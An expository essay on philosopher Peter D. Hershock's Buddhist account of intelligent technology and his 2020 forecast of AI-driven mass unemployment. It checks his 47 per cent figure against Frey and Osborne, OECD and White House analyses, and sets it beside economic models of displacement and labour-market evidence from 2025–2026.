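# Peter D. Hershock on automation, work and structural unemployment

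## What Hershock means by technology, karma and a predicament

Peter D. Hershock is a philosopher in Honolulu who uses Buddhist ideas to judge new technologies. Since 2020 he has warned that machines may take over a large share of paid work. He tends to give this warning in a few sentences within a much longer argument about what technology is, how people's values shape what happens to them, and why some kinds of trouble have no technical solution. The warning makes little sense without that argument, which uses several ordinary words in unusual ways.

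Hershock holds a doctorate in Asian and comparative philosophy and began practising Buddhism with a Korean Zen teacher in 1978, according to AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*. He traces his interest in technology to Bali in the mid-1980s, where he met children who could discuss the American television series *MacGyver* but did not know the *Mahābhārata*, an epic of their own Hindu tradition. His book *Reinventing the Wheel: A Buddhist Response to the Information Age* came out in 1999. Graham (2000), in a review also titled *Reinventing the Wheel*, gave its premise as the claim that modern technology takes attention people once put into building communities. Hershock began *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) while he was a fellow of the Berggruen Institute at Peking University in 2017–18, according to the institute's profile, *Peter Hershock*. At the East-West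 Center in Honolulu, he directed the Asian Studies Development Program and led the Humane Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which runs symposiums and publishes working papers on AI and human values. He is now an adjunct senior fellow there, according to the biography accompanying his talk *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity*.

### Tools and technologies

Hershock (2020), in *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, a working paper for the initiative, distinguishes tools from technologies, though most people use the two words for the same things. A tool has a location and extends a person's capacity for a particular kind of work. People can judge it by how well it does the job, and they can decline to use it, which Hershock calls having "exit rights". A technology is a system of practices, ideas and values. It has no single location, it affects whether and why people do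 things as well as how, and nobody can effectively leave it. He writes, "We do not build or use technologies, we participate in them." He draws the same distinction in nearly the same words in the 2021 book, as passages quoted by Ernest Ng on Buddhistdoor, a Buddhist news site, show.

His main example is guns. A gun is a tool, and a lock that only the gun's registered owner can open will prevent some accidents and crimes. Weapons technology is the wider arrangement that makes it possible, and seemingly reasonable, to hurt people from a distance. It changes how frightened households and rival states think about attack and defence, and locking individual guns does not change that. Hershock also counts social institutions such as investment systems and marriage as technologies, because they give people's intentions a structure and scale they would otherwise lack.

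The line between tools and technologies is less sharp than the working paper suggests. Hershock lists the electricity grid among the tools that people can always opt out of, but in practice very few people can. *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, a Buddhism & AI Initiative essay informed by Hershock's scholarship, is more frank about this difficulty. It concedes that a tool such as the smartphone can become so much a part of daily life that refusing it is practically impossible, and that a new kind of relation has then begun. The distinction is therefore most useful for evaluating an object separately from the way of life that has grown up around it.

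On this reading, it applies readily to employment, though this is a reconstruction and Hershock does not make the application himself in the working paper. He does note there that intelligent machines are moving from factory floors into accounting offices and engineering departments. An accountant who refuses to install a program still has to work in a profession whose clients have come to expect the prices and speed that the program allows.

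Hershock uses "intelligent technology" to mean the joint system of AI, machine learning, big data and constant connection, including the values built into it. He thinks it differs from all earlier technologies, which passively conducted human intentions. A steam engine, for example, does what its operator wants without learning from it. Machine learning systems adjust themselves as they run, so they actively amplify whatever intentions people give them, along with the conflicts among those intentions.

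### Interdependence and karma

The next part of the argument rests on two Buddhist teachings. One, interdependence, holds that nothing exists on its own. On Hershock's strong reading, relations are more basic than the things they connect, and what we call a separate person is an abstraction from relations already under way. In *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI*, a published conversation (Richard and Hershock, 2022), he draws a comparison with astronomy. People still see the sun rise although they accept that the Earth turns, and they can likewise go on feeling like separate individuals while accepting that they are not. He says there that the liberal idea of the individual was a useful fiction because it helped people escape roles that others had fixed for them by gender or ethnicity, but he thinks it should now be given up.

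That is a large metaphysical claim, and Hershock points out that Buddhist philosophers differ on such questions. His argument about technology depends only on a weaker claim, which many non-Buddhists would accept, that people's abilities and desires take shape in their dealings with others and with the systems around them.

Hershock (2020), in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, defines karma as the way in which lasting patterns of values, intentions and actions bring about matching patterns of experience and opportunity. This differs from the popular sense of karma as a cosmic system of reward and punishment, often across several lives. On this view, conflict, trouble and suffering come from what people value and do, not from chance, destiny or natural law. In a Harvard lecture, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, Hershock (2020) gives marriage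 as an everyday example. Doing the right thing may not change how a spouse feels if the intention behind it is wrong, because the values, the intention and the action all have to fit.

Hershock's central example is a spiral of wanting. He argues that to get better at getting what they want, people must also get better at wanting. Because wanting is a feeling of lack, they become practised at feeling that something is missing. Nothing they get can satisfy them for long, because satisfaction would end the wanting, so they seek more and enjoy it less. Hershock describes a similar spiral of control, in which people who grow skilled at controlling their surroundings come to see those surroundings as always needing further control.

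He does not think all desire works like this. A teacher who wants her students to do better than she has done can satisfy that desire only by getting better at understanding many kinds of student and meeting their needs, so the desire improves her and helps them. Buddhists distinguish *taṇhā*, craving that compels a person, from *chanda*, desire that moves a person to practise.

The spiral of wanting is loose as a logical argument, since someone can become very good at finding cheap train tickets without feeling any new lack. It is more plausible as a psychological hypothesis that people grow more disposed to do whatever they do repeatedly. That hypothesis would need evidence, and Hershock offers none in the lecture or the journal paper. Still, it explains why he worries about machines that work exactly as their users wish. If he is right, a system that detects each desire and meets it at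 once would speed up the spiral, which is why he calls the new digital infrastructure a "karmic accelerator".

"In a karmic cosmos, all experienced realities imply responsibility," Hershock writes, which sounds cruel when applied to one person. A clerk who loses her job to software did not bring it on herself by valuing the wrong things. Hershock can reply that the responsibility is shared, since he treats karma as collective as well as personal. In the interview with AI & Faith, he puts much of the blame on technology companies and governments, but insists that none of it could happen without users' willing participation, and suggests that users could withhold their data in "data strikes". This answers the charge of cruelty, but speaking of a shared "we" tends to hide the fact that the people whose values drive automation are often not the people who lose work to it.

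### Problems and predicaments

Hershock relies most on the word "predicament". A problem arises when the usual means to some end stop working, and people can say in advance what would count as a solution. A predicament arises when people become aware of a conflict among their own values, aims and interests. Richard and Hershock explain that people cannot solve a predicament, because the conflict prevents them from agreeing on what a solution would be. They can only resolve it, which requires clarity about where the conflict came from, and then commitment to a less conflicted set of values and to acting on those values.

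Climate change is Hershock's standing example of a predicament. In the Harvard lecture he says that humanity has known for fifty years or more that burning fossil fuels would alter the climate, and has failed to stop. He says conflicts among environmental, economic, political and cultural values block a global commitment, rather than any shortage of science or engineering. The Buddhism & AI Initiative adds that electric vehicles solve the problem of cutting emissions from cars but leave open how much growth or comfort people should give up for future generations.

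Hershock says the spread of AI is a predicament of the same sort, but with much less time to deal with it. In 2020 he thought we had ten or twenty years, whereas the fossil-fuel economy had taken two centuries. He has kept to this view, and in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) distinguishes the technical "alignment problem" of making AI systems deliver what designers and users want from an "alignment predicament", in which AI amplifies the conflicts among those wants. In *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, Hershock (April 2026) grants that AI has great promise for solving problems but maintains that humanity's greatest challenges are predicaments.

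The climate comparison is persuasive up to a point. Two countries can want the same stable climate and both keep burning coal, because each gains most when the other cuts. Hershock can call this a predicament because his definition includes conflicts of interest. But he says that resolving a predicament requires changed values, and an enforceable treaty might end this one without changing anyone's values. Technical progress also matters more than the sharp division allows. A cheaper battery can make a compromise affordable, even though it settles no moral question.

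The comparison with climate change also assumes that the facts about AI and employment are similarly settled. By 2020 the basic climate science was settled and the remaining problem was the failure to act, whereas there were only forecasts of AI's effect on employment, and economists disagreed about them. Someone could accept everything Hershock says about conflicting values and still doubt that the job losses are coming.

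The 2020 texts do not spell out what the conflict over jobs would be, so this paragraph reconstructs it from Hershock's general scheme. In the 2025 essay he lists competition, convenience, choice and control as the values that digital platforms prize. The same person may want instant, cheap service as a customer and a secure living as a worker. A retraining course solves the problem of a worker who lacks a skill, but it does not settle how much convenience a society should give up so that people keep their work. Hershock would call that second question a predicament.

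### The attention economy and smart services

Hershock begins his account of the attention economy with the political economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. In an attention economy, firms profit by capturing people's attention and the data it yields. In what Hershock calls the Attention Economy 1.0, newspapers and broadcasters gathered large audiences and sold advertisers access to them. The internet and the smartphone brought in version 2.0, in which firms target individuals. Version 2.0 favours monopoly because a network becomes more valuable to each member as it grows. Hershock cites a 2017 news report that Google and Facebook were taking 83 per cent of new online advertising revenue worldwide.

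Users of these platforms do "double duty", in Hershock's phrase, as consumers and as producers of the data used to improve machine learning systems. This data connects the attention economy to work. The University of Hong Kong's *Valuing Intelligence*, a lecture handout that follows Hershock's paper closely, warns against using people's own attention to make their intelligence redundant. In other words, people supply, without pay, some of the material from which firms build services that may later do those people's jobs.

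Hershock calls these automated services "smart services". In the Harvard lecture he describes Viv, a voice assistant. A man tells it to send his mother roses for her seventieth birthday, book the restaurant she likes and have a car fetch her. Viv identifies the restaurant from his old messages. Such services at first assist what Hershock calls intelligent human practices, activities that take effort and skill, such as remembering, researching, teaching and parenting. Later they may replace these practices, and he fears that people will then lose the abilities they no longer use, a loss he calls de-skilling.

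A practice in this sense is different from a job. People usually remember phone numbers and raise children without being paid, and much paid work requires very little intelligence. Some practices, such as teaching and research, are also occupations. A smart service can therefore take away a practice without affecting employment, as satellite navigation has done for most drivers. It can also eliminate a tedious job, in which case the worker loses a wage but hardly any skill. Hershock worries about both kinds of loss, often within a few sentences of each other, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

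### Kinds of unemployment

Economists sort unemployment by its cause. Frictional unemployment is the gap between jobs, as when a nurse moves to a new city and looks for six weeks while the hospitals there are hiring. It exists even in good times. Cyclical unemployment comes with recessions. Customers spend less, firms lay people off, and most of the jobs return when spending recovers. Structural unemployment lasts because the available jobs do not match the skills or location of the people looking for work. A recovery does little for an unemployed clerk if the vacancies are for welders three hundred miles away.

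Technological unemployment is caused by machines and can be short or long. A bookkeeper whose job goes to software (economists call this displacement) may find a similar job within two months. If employers in her region have stopped hiring bookkeepers, her unemployment is structural. Retraining and moving help only if enough jobs exist somewhere. If machines did nearly everything more cheaply than people could, there might be too few jobs of any kind, which is a more extreme problem than a mismatch between workers and jobs.

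Hershock does not say in the working paper which of these he expects. He writes of "mass unemployment and underemployment" and of "technological unemployment" without defining the terms. Underemployment means having too few hours or work below one's abilities. He uses "structural" in a different sense, in the phrase "structural risks", for harms that arise when a technology reshapes the settings in which people make decisions, as distinct from accidents and deliberate misuse. Lasting mass unemployment could be structural in both his sense and the economic one.

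In that paper he complains that the people who write ethical principles for AI discuss privacy, safety and fairness at length but, with very few exceptions, ignore lost work. They leave it to politicians as a matter of public policy, while he thinks it belongs to ethics. He has a greater fear than unemployment, though. At a 2021 panel, reported in the East-West Center's *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021), he said that AI on its current course would change how people behave, think and decide, as well as disrupt labour markets and deepen inequality.

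## The 2020 forecast that machines will take over much of human work

Hershock made his most specific statement about jobs in his February 2020 lecture at Harvard. He said that artificial intelligence would carry out "47% of all the core tasks of all job activities" by 2045. He meant the work of doctors, lawyers and professors as well as people on assembly lines. He called this "a real worry", though the loss of human skills worried him more. He credited the figure to the Obama administration, which he said had gathered a group to look at AI's effects on the economy and had worked with scholars from around the world.

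The number is real, but it measures something else, and the Obama administration did not produce it.

### Where the 47 per cent came from

Hershock does not name a document in the lecture. The one that fits his description is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which staff from five of the president's offices wrote after a series of public workshops. They took the 47 per cent figure from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford (Oxford Martin School, 2016). According to the White House summary, 47 per cent of US jobs are at risk from AI and computerisation over roughly the next decade or two. The estimate covers only American jobs, and its horizon ends around 2033 if counted from the original 2013 study. The year 2045 appears in neither the summary nor the Oxford estimate, and it is unclear where Hershock got it.

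Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. This gave them 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and marked each 1 or 0. A 1 meant that existing computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data.

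Frey and Osborne then extended these 70 judgements to the remaining occupations. They thought engineers would struggle for some time to automate handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and dealing with people. Nine ratings in the database measured these difficulties, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They used a statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier) to estimate from the 70 marked occupations how the ratings related to the marks, and to give every occupation a score, f. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts this score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5. They classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 0.7, which corresponds to a score of about 0.85. High-risk occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent worked in medium-risk occupations and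 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

The researchers fitted the model to their marks for half of the 70 occupations and tested how well it predicted their marks for the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is evidence that they judged consistently, but their marks could still be wrong because, as Frey and Osborne point out, nobody can know whether a machine can do an occupation until one does it.

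They also estimated only what might be technically possible over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", not how many people would lose their jobs. They took the mix of jobs in 2010 as fixed and left out any new jobs that the technology might create.

Hershock's version changes the date of Frey and Osborne's estimate and also what the 47 per cent measures. Frey and Osborne estimated something like the share of workers in occupations that machines could probably do entirely. In a country with a hundred workers, 47 would be in danger and the other 53 might notice very little. Hershock described something closer to machines taking over 47 per cent of the tasks in every job, in which case each worker would lose almost half of her work but nobody's job would disappear.

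Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, started from tasks and estimated that machines could completely displace only 9 per cent of jobs. The White House set this estimate beside the much higher Oxford figure. The OECD researchers argued that machines take over tasks, and that an occupation is a bundle of tasks which are rarely all easy to automate. A school-bus driver, for example, drives and also looks after children. White House economists estimated that self-driving vehicles threatened 30 to 40 per cent of school-bus jobs, against 60 to 100 per cent of jobs on city and intercity buses, where driving is most of the work. Frey and Osborne had also asked about tasks, but only for the 70 occupations they marked by hand. For the other 632 they relied on the nine ratings, which can easily miss a task that is hard to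 automate in an otherwise routine job.

Hershock's source gives even less support for his inclusion of doctors, lawyers and professors. The forecast that reached the White House was mainly about drivers, clerks and cashiers. When the White House economists sorted the Oxford results by pay, they found that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour were high-risk, but only 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. The OECD researchers found a similar pattern by education, with 44 per cent of American workers who had not finished high school in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree or more.

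Hershock was giving a lecture, not writing a research paper, and some of his other numbers are loose too. He says that each of Instagram's thirteen staff became a "multi-hundred millionaire" when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion, but an even split would come to about $77 million each. An accurate version of his claim about work would be that in 2013 two researchers thought nearly half of American workers were in occupations that machines could probably do within a decade or two, and that a rival method put the share of jobs at 9 per cent. Even 9 per cent would be more than twelve million American jobs, so there is still reason to worry, but Hershock's figure gives no reason to expect AI to do half of all human work by 2045.

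### Machines that learn and innovate

His expectation rests more on his contrast between earlier machines, which passively carried out human intentions, and machines that learn. In the lecture he goes further and says the new machines "are capable of innovating", which he regards as unprecedented. In *Inequality, Social Cohesion and the Post-Pandemic Acceleration of Intelligent Technology*, a working paper from May 2020, he adds that they rewrite the code that determines their behaviour. He compares their spread to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution some 500 million years ago that produced the main groups of animals. In his journal article of the same year, he lists law clerks, counsellors and researchers among the forms the new automated services are taking.

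Hershock's best example in the lecture is IBM's Watson. He says that, given ten-year-old research on cancer enzymes, the system read more than 70,000 medical papers in an afternoon and predicted seven of the nine major discoveries of the following decade. If the story is accurate, it is impressive evidence that a machine can find promising leads in a large body of papers. But scientists had already made those discoveries before Watson predicted them, and somebody had chosen the question and the papers. We can't infer from the example how many researchers a laboratory could do without.

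Hershock went further than the people whose figure he used. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the next decades, and the White House wrote that AI could not replicate creativity or human judgement. They expected machines to reach some skilled work, including legal writing and programming, but considered more occupations safe than many people would now accept. The economist Luis Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk that a lot of knowledge work, including diagnosis, writing and research, could be automated even if the technology stopped improving tomorrow. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, cites a warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI might automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei's warning is also a forecast, and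 his company sells the technology. By including the professions, Hershock misreported the 2016 estimates but came closer than they did to the present debate.

He also expected the change to come quickly, within ten or twenty years, which is before his own date of 2045. Speed matters for employment, though he does not spell out how. If an occupation shrinks over two generations, most of its members can retire and their children can train for something else, but if it shrinks in ten years, people lose their jobs in mid-career. The White House cites research on earlier layoffs showing that, a decade or more later, workers still earned at least 10 per cent less than they had before.

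### The pandemic and the workplace

Three months after the lecture, much of the world was working from home. In the May paper, Hershock argued that emergencies speed up history because governments and firms try at full scale what they would otherwise have tested for years. Online shopping and delivery had let millions of people obey stay-at-home orders. He feared that technology companies would use the emergency to make remote work, e-commerce and online teaching a permanent part of public policy, and that these systems would spread too quickly for anyone to think through the consequences.

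The paper contains no forecast of job losses. It is mostly about schools, and it comes closest to automation where Hershock discusses their budgets. In the United States, about 6 per cent of state-school pupils had taken most of their courses online, according to 2016 figures. By May 2020 nearly all pupils were finishing the year online. Hershock expected tax revenues to collapse and the savings promised by educational software to become "almost impossible to resist". He also imagined a generation growing up with artificially intelligent teachers, and with voice assistants that could act as playmates and nannies. He presents this as a danger to children, who learn empathy and social skills face to face, though it can also be read as a prediction that machines would replace teachers and childminders. He mentions that schools could instead create work by hiring more teachers and making classes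 smaller to keep pupils apart.

In his October paper, Hershock notes that intelligent machines are spreading into office work and that algorithms now help to decide who gets a job. He asks what happens if these algorithms limit people's prospects because of their own past or the pasts of their relatives and friends. A firm can correct biased data, but even a fair and accurate system might repeatedly deny the same opportunities to the same people, and he thinks better engineering cannot settle whether that is acceptable. This harm can occur even if the number of vacancies stays the same, because the chance of getting one may become more unequal.

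Hershock discusses inequality in both papers. In May he wrote that nothing in the record of the large technology companies suggested that their faster spread would reduce inequalities of wealth, income, opportunity or risk. In October he described wealth and opportunity as funnelling upwards to the firms that hold people's attention. These claims concern who gains from the technology, and they could be true even with full employment. Such inequality would also make job losses worse, because the savings from automation would go largely to people who had lost nothing.

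### General AI and what agents do now

Hershock's case rested on the assumption that machines would stay narrow for a long time. In the lecture, he said that general AI might be 50, 200 or 1,000 years away and that nobody knew. In his journal article, he calls the threat from it "a long distant worry". In the conversation published in 2022, Richard and Hershock still place it far beyond the ten to twenty years in which Hershock expected a crisis of values.

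That now looks too slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR found that the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and that this had been doubling roughly every seven months. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR's tests mostly involve software, so they cannot show whether anyone has built general AI, a term with no agreed test. But in 2020 Hershock called machine intelligences "super fast, but very narrow", and systems that can write programs, draft documents and do research are no longer very narrow. The error does little harm to his argument about jobs, because he thought that narrow machines would be enough to upset human work, and more capable ones should upset it sooner.

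Even so, a model with a time horizon of eight hours could not simply replace an employee who works an eight-hour day. By definition, the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so somebody has to check its work, which may take a good part of the time saved. METR also tests the model on defined tasks with answers that can be scored, while an employed programmer spends part of the week finding out what a client really wants, choosing which fault to fix first and taking responsibility when the result breaks.

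Taking a task away can even make the remaining job more valuable. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that in many occupations automation would free people for other tasks, and the White House gave the example of travelling sales staff who could work while the car drove itself. Gardels reports in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* that the economist David Autor thinks AI is more likely to help nurses and production managers than to displace them, because it gives them knowledge that only doctors or specialists used to have.

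But people can lose their jobs to automation even if those jobs can't be fully automated. Suppose ten bookkeepers each spend half their week entering invoices, and software takes over that task. None of the ten jobs has been fully automated, so none would be included in an estimate of completely displaced jobs, like the OECD's 9 per cent. Yet five people could now do all the remaining work. The other five would keep their jobs only if lower prices brought the firm enough new business. Otherwise, there would have to be new jobs for them elsewhere.

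## The doubt that new jobs will replace the lost ones, tested to 2026

Automation causes mass unemployment only if the people who lose their work don't find other work, and Hershock says very little about why they wouldn't. In the Harvard lecture, he goes straight from the share of tasks that machines will take over to the loss of human skills. The East-West Center reported that he predicted disruption and inequality when he discussed his 2021 book, but both could happen without reducing the number of jobs. *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* ends with two chapters on "course correction", whose titles name data governance and education as the means.

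Hershock's doubt about replacement jobs is mostly implicit. In 2020 he predicted "mass unemployment and underemployment", which implies that new work will not keep up with job losses. The argument below is a reconstruction. The first three steps come from his lecture, the Hong Kong handout and his 2020 journal article. The last two are additions, because the conclusion does not follow without them.

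1. Machines that learn will take over service and professional work as well as factory work. The University of Hong Kong handout predicts a "massive displacement" of service workers, researchers, doctors, lawyers, accountants, engineers and designers.
2. People who use digital services supply, without pay, the data that improve these machines.
3. Digital networks favour monopoly, so a few firms collect most of the gains.
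4. (Added.) Those firms employ few people, and the money they make does not create enough work elsewhere.
5. (Added.) Machines will learn new kinds of work at least as fast as displaced people can.

If all five are true, new jobs will not make up for the lost ones.

### Instagram and monopoly

Successful networks absorb their competitors or draw away their members. Hershock's example is Facebook's purchase of Instagram, the photo-sharing company. He is right about its 13 employees and the announced price of $1 billion, but he dates the purchase to 2013 or 2014 and talks as if Facebook paid in cash. Facebook announced the deal in April 2012, offering about $300 million in cash and the rest in its own shares. The shares then fell, and the deal was worth roughly $715 million when it closed that September.

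Hershock uses the example to show that a rich firm can buy any newcomer that threatens it, concentrating wealth in very few hands. He draws no conclusion from it about employment, but other writers have. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose book *The Second Machine Age* (2014) he cites on the "winner takes all" economy, compared Instagram's tiny team with the film company Kodak, which once employed about 145,000 people.

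Read that way, the Instagram example would only weakly support the missing step about firms that need few workers. Digital cameras had ruined most of Kodak's film business before Instagram existed. Amazon, one of the seven giants on Hershock's list, employed about 1.3 million people at the end of 2020. And a company's payroll leaves out both the jobs it destroys at competitors and the work it creates for others, such as small shops that find customers on Instagram.

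Monopoly could reduce employment in another way, which Hershock does not mention. Suppose software halves the cost of drafting a contract. If law firms compete, they have to cut their fees, and clients either order more contracts or spend the savings on something else. Either way, somebody gets more work. A firm without competitors can keep its fee the same and take the savings as profit. Its owners will spend or invest some of that profit, but rich people tend to save more of each extra dollar, so less of it may become demand for other people's labour.

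### Double duty

Netflix subscribers do "double duty" by paying for the service and training it. According to the handout, its algorithm earns $1 billion a year by getting them to choose a film within about 90 seconds, before they leave for another service. The system learns from their viewing records what they like to watch, but not how to do their jobs. Much of the data Hershock describes is like this, and it mainly threatens jobs in sales, advertising and recommendation.

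The argument fits later language models better, because developers trained them on text and code that people had written, often as part of their work. For example, programmers' answers on public forums helped train systems that now answer the same questions.

Even in her case, though, the lack of pay is mainly a question of fairness. If developers had paid her for every answer, their systems could still do her job just as well. Payment would give her some income and might slow the training by making it more expensive, but it would not create a new job for her.

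Double duty matters more for how fast machines learn. When people do a new kind of work on a computer, they leave records that developers can use to train a system to do it too. This makes it more plausible that machines could keep up with new occupations. The argument applies much less to home carers or heat-pump installers, whose work leaves few such records.

### How automation has created work before

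Autor (2024) cites a Gallup poll in which three-quarters of American adults said they believed AI would lead to fewer jobs, a fear he calls "misplaced". The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) described the industrialised world as "awash in jobs" and cited an American unemployment rate of 3.5 per cent. That figure dates from about three years after the pandemic recession began, when few firms were making much use of generative AI. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that growth in other sectors can more than make up for jobs lost to technology, provided total spending in the economy holds up. The worry about monopoly profits would matter to that condition.

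Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain how new jobs replace lost ones. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, and these bring labour back (the reinstatement effect).

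A simple equation shows how these effects combine:

W × L = s × Y

Here W is the average wage, L is the number of workers, Y is the value of everything the economy produces, and s is the share of that value that goes to workers. Suppose Y is 100 and s is 60 per cent, so workers earn 60 in total. Automation then cuts their share to 55 per cent. If output rises to 110, they earn 60.5, and demand for labour rises slightly. If output rises only to 103, they earn about 56.7, and at unchanged wages roughly one job in eighteen disappears. New tasks could raise the share again.

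Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than highly productive automation. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, eliminates a job without making anyone else much richer. Hershock emphasises how fast and inventive the new machines are, but those qualities would also strengthen the productivity effect.

The historical record partly supports both sides. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced American labour demand by about 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35 per cent. New tasks had stopped keeping pace with displacement long before the current AI systems arrived. But mass unemployment did not follow, because output continued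 to grow and much of the effect was on wages.

Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so our inability to name the new jobs of 2050 is poor evidence that there won't be any. But those titles appeared over 78 years, and people who lose their jobs need work much sooner than that. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) caution that there is limited systematic evidence on how technology affects labour demand over the long run.

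### If expertise stops being scarce

AI would have to differ from earlier machines in an important way for this process to fail. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson help identify that difference by arguing that automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and the occupation shrinks. If it removes the skilled tasks, more people can do what is left, so pay falls and the occupation may grow.

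Computers took over routine data entry from accounting clerks, who were left with harder problems. Their pay rose as their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as cataloguing and pricing, and kept handling stock. Their pay fell and their numbers rose. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over about four decades.

On this account, an AI system that takes over expert tasks makes a job easier to get and worse paid, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. A trained translator might end up correcting machine translations for half her old rate, competing with people who have never studied translation. She would be underemployed, which Hershock also predicted, but she would not appear in the unemployment figures.

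Mass unemployment would require AI to take over simple and skilled tasks at the same time, and then new tasks as they appear, for less than anyone could live on. In the past, machines usually couldn't do a new task at first, so people earned a living from it while engineers worked out how to automate it. A system that could learn the task from a written description would remove that delay. People would keep the work that customers want a person to do, that the law reserves for people, or that robots do badly, but nobody knows how many jobs that would be.

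Hershock was therefore right to stress that the new machines learn. But he gives no argument that they will learn new work before people can build careers in it.

### A surplus of jobs alongside unemployment

Even if there are plenty of new jobs, the people who lost the old ones may not get them. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* projects that changes in the world economy will create 170 million jobs by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. The Forum based this on a survey of more than 1,000 employers and on data covering about 1.2 billion jobs.

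Suppose that 60 per cent of the displaced workers (an invented figure) move into new jobs. About 55 million people then do so, and 37 million lose their jobs without finding others. School-leavers, migrants and people returning to work fill the other 115 million new jobs. Employment still rises by 78 million, as the Forum projected. If a mismatch with the vacancies keeps the 37 million out of work, their unemployment is structural.

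If a fraction m of the 92 million displaced workers move into new jobs, the number left behind is (1 − m) × 92 million. The 170 million new jobs reduce that number only if they raise m, that is, if the displaced workers can do and reach them.

Many of the workers who lose their jobs may not be able to take the new ones. The World Economic Forum expects the largest job growth among farmworkers, delivery drivers and construction workers, and some of the largest losses among cashiers and administrative assistants. A cashier in Leeds, for example, will not take a farm job in Kenya. Employers also expected 11 of every 100 workers to need training by 2030 but be unlikely to get it.

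The projection is weaker as evidence about AI because it also includes the effects of ageing populations, the move to green energy and slower economic growth. The Forum attributes only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and related information technology. These numbers also rest on the expectations of employers surveyed before AI systems could do long pieces of work on their own.

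### Employment evidence from 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records from the American payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared workers of different ages. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

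Some of this could have had other causes, such as technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. To account for problems at particular companies, the researchers compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, and still found a relative decline of 13 per cent for the youngest group. They found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and much less where people use it as an aid.

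In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) studied about 285,000 American firms and identified adopters of generative AI by their advertisements for staff to integrate it. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. The fall came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing them.

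Both studies support Hershock's prediction that machines would displace white-collar workers. They provide much less evidence on whether new jobs replace the lost ones. A payroll record can show that a firm no longer employs a 23-year-old as a programmer, but not whether she is unemployed, teaching mathematics or back at university.

Other researchers have found very little effect. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent on either. Users saved about 3 per cent of their time. About 8 per cent of workers had new tasks because of the chatbots, such as teachers who now had to check homework for AI use. This is a small instance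 of reinstatement, though it added tasks to existing jobs and did not create new jobs.

In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported no clear sign that Americans had moved between occupations faster since ChatGPT appeared than in earlier periods of technological change. This is evidence against a sudden upheaval across the whole economy, but a fall in hiring among one age group could easily be too small to show up in the overall figures.

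Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller note that AI affects mainly white-collar jobs, whereas earlier waves of technology mostly affected middle- and low-skilled ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), their study of individual firms with Menaka Hampole, suggests how both sets of findings could be right. They measured how far AI could do the tasks of workers at American firms between 2010 and 2023. Demand for the most exposed occupations fell relative to others, but firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people overall, so the total effect on employment was small. This is the economists' mechanism, although most of the period came before generative AI.

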